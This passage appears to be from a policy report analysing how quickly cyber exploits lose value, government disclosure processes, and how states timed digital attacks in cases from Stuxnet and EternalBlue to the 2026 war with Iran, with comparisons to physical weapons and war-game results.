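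A jump in zero-days would be hard to interpret because it could mean either that owners were using up old exploits or that AI had helped attackers find new ones. To tell which, investigators would have to estimate when the attackers built their tools, which they can sometimes do from traces in the code. So far, the evidence counts against a large, conspicuous rush to use exploits, but it is much weaker evidence against a quiet rush by spies.

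### Disclosure rules, early access and ExTRUST

Governments can end an exploit's life by telling the software's maker about the flaw. In the United States, officials from several agencies weigh whether to do so under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They are supposed to disclose a flaw when the public interest in fixing it outweighs the government's interest in exploiting it. The process became public knowledge after the press alleged that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw, which the agency denied. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017.

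Clary argued that RAND's figures made secrecy look reasonable. If outsiders find only about 6 percent of a stockpile in a year, keeping a flaw secret adds little risk to the public, and an honest process would rarely lead to disclosure. AI weakens that reasoning by making it more likely that someone else will soon find the flaw, which reduces what an agency gains from secrecy and increases the risk to everyone who runs the software. Disclosure would also be more likely to make a rival's copy of the same exploit useless. However, a strict deadline could backfire, because an agency that had to give up every exploit after two years would have a reason to use each one shortly before then.

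China, by contrast, has required makers of network products since 2021 to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days. According to IAPS, the state either passes flaws on to developers or keeps them for its own operations. If AI helps Chinese companies find more flaws, some may end up in the state's stockpile, at least until the makers fix them.

Giving defenders early access to new AI models, as in Glasswing, shortens the lives of attackers' exploits without any government having to give up its own. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this as a race in which an AI developer decides when each side gets its new model. The defender has to complete every step of patching, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from the patch. Giving the defender the model first helps because of the gap it creates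 between the two sides' abilities, not because of how strong the model is. Releasing it to both at once doesn't help the defender and can even hurt the defender, because the attacker's route is still shorter.

Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of those abilities from a panel of language models, so the precise results deserve caution. Their game also begins with neither side having found anything, so it leaves out a state that already has a stockpile when the defender's head start begins. Such a state would learn from the public announcement of early access that its exploits are about to become less reliable. Early access could therefore increase use-or-lose pressure for a few months, even though it makes everyone safer in the long run. The counts for 2026 give little sign that it did increase this pressure.

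ExTRUST, a proposal by the German researchers Thomas Reinhold, Christian Reuter and colleagues, would let rival states give up the exploits they have in common. Each state enters encrypted descriptions of its exploits, in a standard form, into a shared system. The system compares the lists without revealing their contents and identifies only the exploits that appear on more than one list. The states can then consider reporting those flaws to the makers of the affected products. If they do, each state loses only exploits that another state also had.

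If overlap is as low as RAND's data suggest, ExTRUST would retire very few exploits. It would be more useful if AI led everyone to the same flaws, but by then defenders might be patching those flaws anyway. A state could also leave its best exploits off the list, or enter flaws it didn't intend to give up to learn whether a rival had them.

A match would also be dangerous until the makers released a patch. Both sides would learn through ExTRUST that they know the same flaw, and in the model by Schramm and colleagues, that is when both attack. The states would have to agree beforehand to report every match to the maker immediately, and protect their own most important systems while they waited for the fix.

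## How fast digital weapons lose value after use, compared with physical arms

An unused exploit may work for years. The two best-known digital weapons also kept working after their first use, although strategists often assume that an exploit works only once. Stuxnet probably sabotaged the same plant for more than two years before anyone identified it. EternalBlue did its most visible damage after Microsoft had released a patch and anyone could download the exploit.

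### Stuxnet's years of quiet sabotage

Most specialists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. At Iran's Natanz plant, thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas in linked groups called cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version of the malware, apparently active by late 2007, that closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant and took over the monitoring system so that operators saw nothing wrong. The institute could not say why the attackers spared the other twelve cascades, but it noted that such an attack could damage many centrifuges without destroying enough of them to make the operators suspicious. The centrifuges often broke anyway, which helped hide the sabotage.

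Later versions changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* dates the first wave of these to June 22, 2009, and reports that it did not spread well enough. In 2010 the makers added a more powerful way of spreading from USB sticks. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how the makers combined many components to improve their chances, including zero-day exploits and code that hid changes to the machinery from its operators. Stuxnet used four zero-days. It also reached about 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with enriching uranium, and each gave somebody another chance to notice it.

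International inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010, Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded only that Stuxnet could have caused the breakage, which was worse than Iran's usual losses. In a later assessment quoted by the Iran Times, their institute found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The loss still mattered because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of that type, which would make 1,000 about 7 or 8 percent of all it could ever build.

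In June 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus reported the Stuxnet malware after examining a computer in Iran that kept restarting. On August 2 Microsoft patched the flaw that Stuxnet exploited through USB sticks, and in December it patched the last of the four zero-days Stuxnet used, six months after the discovery.

Whether Stuxnet was a single-use weapon depends on what counts as a use. The operation as a whole ended when outsiders explained what Stuxnet did, but it consisted of many small acts of sabotage. Its makers limited the damage from each act so that they could strike again, which in Axelrod and Iliev's terms meant accepting less damage in exchange for more stealth. A state that wanted to wreck the whole plant in one night could not have done this, so how long Stuxnet stayed usable is a poor guide to how long a digital weapon would last in a war.

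Security specialists had noticed some of the four flaws as early as late 2008, iTnews reports, and a Polish hacking magazine published details of one in April 2009. That flaw kept working for more than a year because Microsoft did not patch it. The USB flaw remained useful after Stuxnet. Microsoft's 2010 patch was incomplete, and the company had to issue another in 2015. As late as 2016, the Russian security company Kaspersky was still detecting attacks using that flaw on more of its customers' computers than attacks using any other. Criminals could use it against people with old software, but it was useless for further secret sabotage at Natanz, where the staff now knew that their instruments might be showing false readings.

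Sabotage at Natanz continued by other means. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and that another explosion and a blackout hit Natanz in April 2021. David Albright suspected that the saboteurs behind the blackout had cut the main and backup power together so that the centrifuges would shake themselves apart as they slowed. Iran blamed Israel for the 2021 attack. Saboteurs who use explosives can also lose access after one attack, because guards change their routines and search for accomplices.

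### EternalBlue after the secret was out

The NSA had EternalBlue for more than five years and used it to collect intelligence, according to the *Washington Post*. The exploit used a flaw in how Windows computers share files and printers, and it let an attacker take over a machine without its owner clicking on anything. It kept working through repeated use, which is strong evidence against the idea that a digital weapon becomes useless after one use. Because the NSA used it for spying, victims had little reason to investigate.

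After EternalBlue was stolen, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used it to lock files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand payment. British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to North Korea. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a free patch had been available since March. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran, but EternalBlue still worked on unpatched computers.

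NotPetya followed on June 27, 105 days after the patch. Russian military intelligence planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there through companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. A former White House official estimated the damage at $10 billion. EternalBlue was only partly responsible for the spread. NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched computer could give it access to hundreds of patched ones.

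The NSA's monopoly may have ended before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had been using versions of related NSA tools since at least March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traces of an American attack. If so, using the tools had exposed them to a rival, which then used them without revealing that it had them, so the NSA would have gone on treating them as secret.

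An exploit's owner can therefore lose the secret long before potential victims are safe. Secrecy accounted for most of the exploit's value to the NSA, because an intelligence agency wants to enter well-defended networks unnoticed, whose administrators patch quickly once a flaw is public. North Korea and Russia wanted disruption, which they could still cause because many administrators had not patched.

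More recent cases follow the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes two of the three flaws most often exploited in the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before a patch existed, and three more did so after Microsoft released patches in late July. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups began exploiting a flaw in software from the German company SAP only after it was patched in April. Groups that started after a patch had no secret to protect and a strong reason to attack before their targets installed it, while those that knew of a flaw before the patch could have waited.

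### How quickly defenders install patches

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Defenders have more reason to patch these than any others. Yet Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover 13,000 organizations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

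Defenders kept up their effort, but the median organization had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyzes the underlying records from the security company Qualys, each of which covers one flaw on one system. The number of records linked to CISA's catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before, but 35 percent were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27 percent in 2024, and about 9 percent seemed likely to stay open indefinitely.

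An exposed exploit keeps most of its value for a criminal who will take any victim, but it may lose nearly all of it for a military planner with a single target. Suppose an attacker needs to enter any one of ten machines on a network, and each has an independent 35 percent chance of still being vulnerable after four weeks. The attacker then has a nearly 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The true chance is lower, because machines in one organization tend to get their patches together. An attacker who needs one particular machine, such as the computer that controls a radar, has only a 35 percent chance, and possibly much less if the owner is careful.

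These averages also come from ordinary organizations, and armed forces may fix flaws faster or more slowly. Patching varies by type of equipment too. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that organizations fully fixed about 54 percent of flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks, which are most exposed to attackers.

### What minus seven days means

Mandiant measures the "time to exploit," the average number of days from a maker's release of a patch to attackers' first exploitation of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021–22 and five for 2023. It fell to minus one day in 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts it at an estimated minus seven days for 2025.

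A negative number means that exploitation came before the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 24 days before its patch and another 10 days after, the average is minus seven, although neither flaw has a seven-day gap and users of the second had ten days to protect themselves. The average also doesn't measure how long a zero-day lasts after its first use, because a few flaws exploited very early can lower it a lot.

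The figure also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, a small fraction of all flaws. Mandiant's set for 2023 contained 138, of which 97 were zero-days, meaning attackers exploited them before a patch existed. The average can therefore fall because zero-days make up more of the set, even if attackers get no faster at exploiting flaws after a patch. It can also fall because investigators get better at spotting zero-days or at tracing an attack back to its start.

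By contrast, another security firm, Flashpoint, found that more than 80 percent of the exploited flaws it had tracked over four years already had a patch or workaround, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. Flashpoint's average time from public disclosure to the first observed exploitation fell from 745 days to 44 in about five years. Both firms see attackers moving faster, but they disagree about whether a typical attack begins before or after the fix, mainly because they count different flaws.

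| Figure | From | To | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, average time to exploit | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | −7 days |
| Flashpoint, average time to exploit | Public disclosure | First observed exploitation | 44 days |
| Verizon, median time to fix | Detection by the organization | Full fix | 43 days |
| Abbasi, median time to close | Detection on one system | Fix on that system | 9 days |

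deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, writes that the window between disclosure and exploitation has "largely vanished." That is fair as a warning to defenders, who can no longer count on a quiet month after an announcement. For an attacker, another window has stayed open, the one between the release of a patch and its installation on the target. In Verizon's data it got longer.

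Mandiant's figure of minus seven days measures when exploitation starts, so it does not show that zero-days are becoming single-use. Showing that would require measuring the time from an exploit's first use to the day it stops working against the target its owner cares about.

### The cost of keeping five weapons ready

Digital weapons have to be replaced as they fail. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated that the Marine Corps would have to spend roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years to have at least five working weapons at all times.

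In the basic plan, the Marines acquire 20 items a year: 15 exploits, three implants and two payloads. An implant is a program that keeps access open after an exploit has gained it. Each item expires at a time that the model draws at random from a range for its type of software. Tierney and colleagues took the price of an exploit, about $630,000 to $1.9 million, from the exploit broker Zerodium's published list, and assumed that an implant costs four times as much.

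The model counts any five working items as "five working weapons," so five exploits with no payload would qualify. A commander who wanted five complete weapons, each with access to a particular target, would probably need a larger budget. However, 100 items over five years often leave far more than five working at once.

Most of the spread between $125 million and $375 million comes from how complex the items are, which affects their cost. Lifespan made little difference when Tierney and colleagues based it on past exploited flaws or major software releases, but it mattered a great deal when they assumed that every minor update stops an exploit from working. Under that assumption, the Marines would need 200 items, and the most complex set would cost about $625 million.

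Minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, so the owner of an exploit has to check whether it still works about 18 times a year for phones and about twice a year for industrial systems. Most updates leave any given flaw alone, so the $625 million is a worst case. But even when the flaw survives, an update can rearrange the surrounding code enough to break the exploit, and a programmer then has to adjust the exploit.

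Tierney and colleagues also estimated how long 233 real flaws had been usable. The median was 63 days for desktop software, 91 for phones, 167 for industrial controls and 510 for business networking equipment. These are far shorter than the 6.9 years that RAND found for BUSBY's private stockpile, partly because most of the 233 flaws had been caught after attackers used them, whereas BUSBY's exploits were mostly still secret. The estimates are also shorter because Tierney and colleagues didn't know when each flaw had entered the code, so they started counting at the last major release before its discovery, even if the flaw had survived several earlier ones. The median for industrial controls is based on only eight flaws, which is too few to use for budget planning.

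### Shells, missiles and the Excalibur

Ordinary ammunition ages much more slowly than digital weapons. In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine 155-millimeter cluster shells that had been in storage since the Cold War or shortly after. A guided missile has a shorter shelf life because it contains batteries, seals and electronics as well as propellant. When Lockheed Martin began refurbishing the US Army's ATACMS missiles, it said the work would reset their ten-year shelf life. The Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years and is still on alert, although the Air Force has had to replace its motors and guidance systems at a cost of billions of dollars.

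Physical weapons also need upkeep, sometimes a lot, but their owners can mostly schedule it. Engineers can take a few missiles out of storage each year, test them and estimate when the rest will need new motors. An enemy has little influence on how fast propellant ages, but a software company can make an exploit useless at any time.

Money also goes further with shells. In late 2023 the head of NATO's military committee said the price of a 155-millimeter shell had risen to about 8,000 euros. At that price, the low end of the Marine Corps estimate, $25 million a year, would buy roughly 3,000 shells. Ukraine has fired more than that in a day, but unfired shells would probably still work in twenty years. If the Marines stopped spending for twenty years, their exploits would target software that hardly anyone runs. However, an exploit that opens an enemy's air defenses might achieve something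 that 3,000 shells could not.

Firing one of 3,000 shells leaves the other 2,999 as effective as before, but if using an exploit exposes it, every copy may become worthless at once.

Some physical weapons have the same problem because they depend on a signal or a computer that the enemy can interfere with. Excalibur is a 155-millimeter shell that steers itself to its target by GPS and costs about $100,000. Ukraine received it in 2022. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that about 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine began using them. Within six weeks the rate fell to 6 percent because Russian forces learned to jam the satellite signals. At those rates, the average cost per hit rose from about $143,000 to about $1.7 million. The *Washington Post*, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, also reported that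 the rate fell below 10 percent and that Ukraine stopped using the shell in 2023.

Jamming made Excalibur shells less accurate, although the shells themselves had not changed and their explosive was as powerful as ever. A shell still in its crate in Texas would be as inaccurate over a jammed battlefield as one from a Ukrainian depot. Excalibur therefore lost value the way an exploit does, with all copies affected together as a result of use. Once precise shells started hitting their command posts, the Russians had a strong reason to adapt. Everyone already knew that the shell used GPS, so the Russians needed only enough jammers in the right places.

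A jammer protects only the area it covers and only while it is on, and its transmissions reveal roughly where it is, whereas a software patch stays in place and gives off no signal. Ukrainian forces could therefore restore some of the Excalibur shell's accuracy by destroying jammers, or fire it where there were none. The manufacturer can also change the weapon, and Raytheon has developed a version of Excalibur that can home in on a laser spot. Redesigning a shell takes longer than rewriting an exploit, however, and the new shells have to travel to the front.

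The Excalibur case also makes it plausible that a physical advantage could collapse in six weeks during a war, when the enemy is under fire and experimenting every day. Some exploits have kept working against careless targets for longer than that after being exposed. Fast decay is therefore not unique to software. It depends more on whether the weapon relies on something the enemy can easily change, and a plain artillery shell relies on very little of that kind.

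### What survives the loss of a weapon

A state that loses an exploit keeps the people who built it and their tools and habits. In September 2011, a little over a year after Stuxnet was discovered, researchers in Budapest found Duqu, a spying program that shared much of Stuxnet's code. The same developers had evidently kept working. A new version turned up in 2015 in hotels that had hosted negotiations over Iran's nuclear program.

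Help Net Security reports that one espionage group in Mandiant's investigations exploited two zero-days in the same brand of remote-access software within three months. Losing the first evidently did not stop it. Knowledge of a product remains useful after one flaw is lost, because someone who has spent a year reading a company's code knows where its programmers tend to make mistakes.

Access can outlive the exploit that created it, because patching a vulnerability doesn't remove intruders already in the network. In intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hides on network equipment where security software can't run, attackers went undetected for 393 days on average, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median for all espionage intrusions was 122 days. Both figures leave out the most successful intrusions, because they cover only those that were eventually discovered.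 Even so, four months is short for a state that wants to be inside a network when a war begins. It would need to break in again several times a year, or run enough intrusions at once that some are always in place.

Attackers can also use their access to develop new exploits. The BRICKSTORM attackers, whom Google Threat Intelligence Group links to China, took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code and internal development documents. With a product's source code, they could look for flaws that are hard to find without it and use them against the company's customers. A company that discovers the theft can remove the intruders, but it can't take back the code, and rewriting a large product takes years.

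## How states have timed digital attacks in crises, wars and war games

The decay of digital weapons affects the risk of war only if governments consider it when deciding when to attack. To tell whether they do, we need to know what weapons a government held, whether it feared losing them, when it used them and what determined the timing. The public record usually establishes the dates but contains little evidence of the fears, because officials rarely explain what they thought an enemy was about to discover.

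### Two American plans that went unused

In March 2011, as Muammar Qaddafi's forces closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Obama administration considered opening its air campaign in Libya by hacking the country's air defenses. According to *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare in Attack Plan on Libya* (Schmitt and Shanker, 2011), the aim was to stop early-warning radars from passing information to missile batteries. Officials thought the attack had a good chance of working and would not spread beyond Libyan networks, but they rejected it, and aircraft, drones and cruise missiles struck the radars and missiles instead. AFP's *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011) quotes a defense official saying the administration was never "close to pulling the trigger."

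Some officials worried about setting a precedent for Russia and China. Others did not want to reveal American capabilities over what seemed a fairly minor threat, and officials could not settle whether the president needed to inform Congress. But senior officials told Schmitt and Shanker that a central reason for not launching a digital attack was the time needed to prepare it. Hackers would have had to find a way into a linked system of radars and missiles, and Benghazi might have fallen before they did.

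The United States may have had no finished digital weapon to use in Libya, so the case is better evidence for Borghard and Lonergan's point that a suitable attack is often not available when a government wants one than for the idea that governments save their best weapons. One official seemed to suggest the latter, comparing such capabilities to a Ferrari that its owner keeps for the big race "unless nothing else can get you there."

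The Ferrari remark also fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which the gain from using an exploit is only what it adds to the next-best option. Libya's air defenses were dangerous but not especially robust, and missiles could destroy them, so hacking would mainly have reduced the risk to pilots. The same reasoning may apply to the raid that killed Osama bin Laden a few weeks later. Planners suggested a much narrower digital attack to keep Pakistani radars from spotting the American helicopters. Officials rejected that too, and the commandos flew in helicopters modified to evade radar.

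*U.S. Had Cyberattack Planned if Iran Nuclear Negotiations Failed* (Sanger and Mazzetti, 2016) describes a larger plan, Nitro Zeus, which would have disabled Iran's air defenses, communications and key parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. The United States held the plan for years without using it, then shelved it after the 2015 nuclear deal. American hackers had reportedly entered Iranian networks to prepare for the attack, and some of that access presumably decayed during the negotiations. If officials felt pressure to use the access before they lost it, the pressure was too weak to make them prefer war to a deal. They may also have kept some of the access for spying, in which case they gave up less by shelving the plan than it seems.

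### A digital attack in place of air strikes

The United States carried out its cyber operation against Iran in June 2019 within hours of President Trump's decision to cancel air strikes. Iran had shot down an American surveillance drone that day, a week after attacks on two tankers that the United States blamed on Iran. According to the *Washington Post*, Cyber Command had been preparing for weeks or even months, and the Pentagon had proposed the operation after the tanker attacks. Cyber Command therefore had the access it needed before the drone was shot down, but Iran's actions and Trump's second thoughts about casualties seem to have determined the timing.

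The *New York Times* later reported that the operation wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to choose tankers to attack. Two months afterward, Iran was still trying to recover the data and restart some of its military communications. Some American officials doubted that the attack was worth the lost intelligence, since it had ended their access to an important network. This loss is consistent with the case for restraint. The administration accepted it because the stakes had risen and a digital attack was preferable to killing people. No official is known to have argued that the access was about to expire.

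The digital attack also achieved less than its planners may have hoped. Iran seized a British-flagged tanker in July, and the United States blamed Iran for drone and missile strikes on Saudi oil plants in September.

### Viasat and the first hours of the invasion of Ukraine

On February 24, 2022, around the hour Russian forces invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia. According to Viasat, the intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. Russia therefore risked losing its access to one company's management network, but it doesn't seem to have used up a rare zero-day.

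Viasat kept the satellite running throughout. It restored some modems remotely, but many customers needed new ones, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. The attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, though they kept generating electricity. Enercon reported in April that it had regained contact with about 95 percent of them.

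The military effect probably didn't last nearly as long as the damage to equipment. Terminals for Starlink, a rival satellite service, began arriving in Ukraine within four days. In March the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, which many took to mean that the army had lost contact with its units. He later explained that the army relied mainly on landlines and had used the satellite link as a backup.

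Russia had been massing troops for months, and by then Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. The Viasat attack was useful because the troops were moving. A week earlier, it would have warned Ukraine and given it time to find substitutes. No public evidence suggests that Putin chose February 24 because Russia was about to lose its access to Viasat. Western officials reported that China had influenced the date by asking Russia to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on February 20, but China denied making the request.

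Russia did not use all its digital attacks at the start of the war either. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off some 24 million customers, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said that Russian hackers had been inside the company since at least May. They had kept their access for seven months of a major war, although Kyivstar might have discovered them on any day. They may have needed that long to reach the most important systems, or preferred to read the traffic first.

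### Israel's pagers and the fear of discovery

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same moment. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israeli intelligence had secretly sold Hezbollah the devices with explosives hidden in the batteries. This was supply-chain sabotage, not hacking, but the pagers had the same main weakness as an exploit, because if anyone had taken one apart and found the explosive, all the others would have become useless.

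According to Israeli and American officials, Israel had meant to save the pagers for the start of an all-out war. It detonated them early because at least two Hezbollah members had reportedly become suspicious. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said that Hezbollah had sent some of the pagers to Iran for inspection. An American official told the journalist Barak Ravid that Israel had described the decision as "a use it or lose it moment." Israel then faced a similar choice with the walkie-talkies, because Hezbollah was sure to examine its other equipment once the pagers had exploded.

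The timing of the pager attack fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, which predicts early use when a weapon's persistence, the chance that it will stay usable if held back, falls sharply. The pagers might have been worth more at the start of a larger war, but Israel no longer expected them to last that long, so it had little to lose by using them.

Israel and Hezbollah had already been exchanging fire for eleven months, so the fear of losing the chance to use the pagers did not create the conflict. On the night before the first explosions, Israel's security cabinet had also made returning residents to the country's north an official war aim. But the decision to detonate the pagers when Israel did may well have brought the larger war forward. Within ten days Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and a ground invasion began soon afterward. Without the suspicions about the pagers,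 Israel might have waited weeks or months, and nobody can say whether a ceasefire would have come first.

### The 2026 war with Iran and a meeting in Tehran

American officials used to say almost nothing about hacking in wartime. That changed with three operations: the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026, and Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the attack on Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

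The Iranian case has the fullest public record. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command were among the "first movers." Matishak reports in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* that Caine said the two commands disrupted communications and sensors and left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively. The Jewish Chronicle, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Israeli agents had spent years watching Tehran through nearly all of its traffic cameras. As the strike approached, they made phones near Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's compound seem busy so that his bodyguards could not receive a warning.

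Any of this access could have disappeared if Iran had found it, but reporting on the decision to attack ties the date to a meeting of Iran's leaders. On February 23 Netanyahu told Trump that Khamenei and his top advisers would meet in one place that Saturday. Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) reports that Trump was already leaning toward a strike but had not decided when, and that the strikes were originally planned for late March or early April. When Israeli intelligence detected a meeting on Saturday morning instead of the evening, the attackers moved the strikes forward again, as Landay, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report in *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle*. Khamenei died in the attack.

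The accounts disagree on some points. Axios also reports that the two governments had considered attacking a week earlier but postponed, partly because of bad weather, which suggests the spring date was not firm. Trump said he expected Iran to attack first, which would make the war preemptive in his view. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the operation had to happen anyway and was only "a question of timing." In Reuters' *Trump green‑lit Iran operation after Netanyahu urged joint assassination of Khamenei* (2026), three people briefed on a later call between the two leaders say the call and a chance to kill Khamenei that would soon pass were a catalyst for Trump's final order.

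Israel had had access to the cameras for years, but the chance to kill Khamenei lasted only hours. Hacking helped to confirm that the meeting was going ahead and made the strike more likely to succeed. But the leaders hurried to catch Khamenei before the meeting broke up, and there is no sign that they feared losing the cameras. If the spring plan was real, a short-lived advantage may have brought forward the start of a major war by about a month. Two days before the attack, American envoys had told Trump that talks with Iran were going nowhere, but another month might have changed that.

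Operators probably didn't use all their capabilities in the first hours. Former officials and cyber operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected Cyber Command to shift toward gathering intelligence and save some capabilities for specific moments later in the war. This forecast resembles what Russia seems to have done with Kyivstar.

The evidence from Venezuela is thinner. Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas, and Caine mentioned Cyber Command among the agencies that cleared a path for the raid. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, calls these remarks vague and stresses that it remains unclear what hacking achieved. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* attributes the collapse of Venezuelan command to electronic warfare "and possibly cyber," and notes that the air defenses stood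 undisguised in the open. The raid followed months of military buildup, so here too the digital attack was one part of an operation with its own timetable.

In the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), Senator Roger Wicker says that planners included digital effects in all three operations from the beginning. Wicker was arguing for stronger cyber forces and had a reason to praise them, but his description fits the known dates. When planners build a digital attack into a bombing campaign or a raid, it normally happens when the aircraft are ready.

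### Why an attack on the first day proves little

Both sides of the debate expect an invader to use digital weapons in the opening hours, either because it fears losing access to its targets or because it was saving the weapons for a war. The Viasat hack and Caine's "first movers" fit both views, so neither example is evidence for one over the other.

Wired-Gov's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* asks whether the war with Iran will show that hacking is most useful for enabling a first strike. Even if it does, that would be a finding about how governments fight, and there is no evidence in any of these cases that leaders chose war because a digital advantage was about to disappear. The pager case does show that fear of discovery can decide when a government escalates a conflict it is already in.

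The best evidence may not be public, because governments keep their decisions about digital weapons secret for decades. A crisis in which leaders nearly attacked to use a digital advantage before it expired, but changed their minds, might leave no trace. However, reporters learned a good deal about the pagers within days and about the Khamenei meeting within hours, so if an expiring exploit had been the main reason for one of the recent wars, someone would probably have said so by now.

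### What rivals do after a digital attack

Valeriano, Jensen and their colleague Ryan Maness have also studied how rivals respond to being hacked. Only 89 of the 272 operations in the Cato Institute paper, about a third, drew a digital response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were mild, such as defacing a website or briefly flooding it with traffic, and 25 were American counterattacks against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. The remaining ten were stronger responses by others, and they followed fewer than 4 percent of the operations.

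Responses usually matched the severity of the original operation or fell below it. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* quotes Valeriano, Jensen and Maness as saying that rivals mostly respond to lower-level incidents and try to check the intrusion rather than dominate the opponent. The count of digital responses leaves out the sanctions and criminal charges that governments also used, and any retaliation that stayed secret.

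The pattern is reassuring about retaliation in ordinary times, but it can't show whether states hurry. The dataset counts a response after two days and one after eleven months as responses within a year, and it doesn't record whether an attacker feared losing its access. Mild retaliation might encourage early use, since in Axelrod and Iliev's die game only the prospect of retaliation gave the owner of a fast-decaying exploit a reason to wait. As Fischerkeller found, the data also contain no crises, so they provide very little evidence about the situation that most worries the pessimists.

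### War games with an exploit against nuclear command

Researchers have used war games to study crises. Fischerkeller cites six that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players launched digital attacks only after they had begun conventional ones. Fear of losing an exploit should produce the opposite order, because bombing puts the enemy's technicians on alert. Some players feared that a digital attack could lead to nuclear war.

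Later games gave a very different result. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game twelve times with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including Harvard, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

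Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams an exploit against the neighbor's nuclear command system. It had a high chance of success and would stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons. The teams knew that it was unclear how long this effect would last or how long the exploit would remain available. Some of these teams also learned that the neighbor had an equivalent exploit against them, while other teams learned only of the neighbor's exploit.

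| What teams did | Exploit only | Exploit, and vulnerable | Vulnerable only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as many | – | – |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

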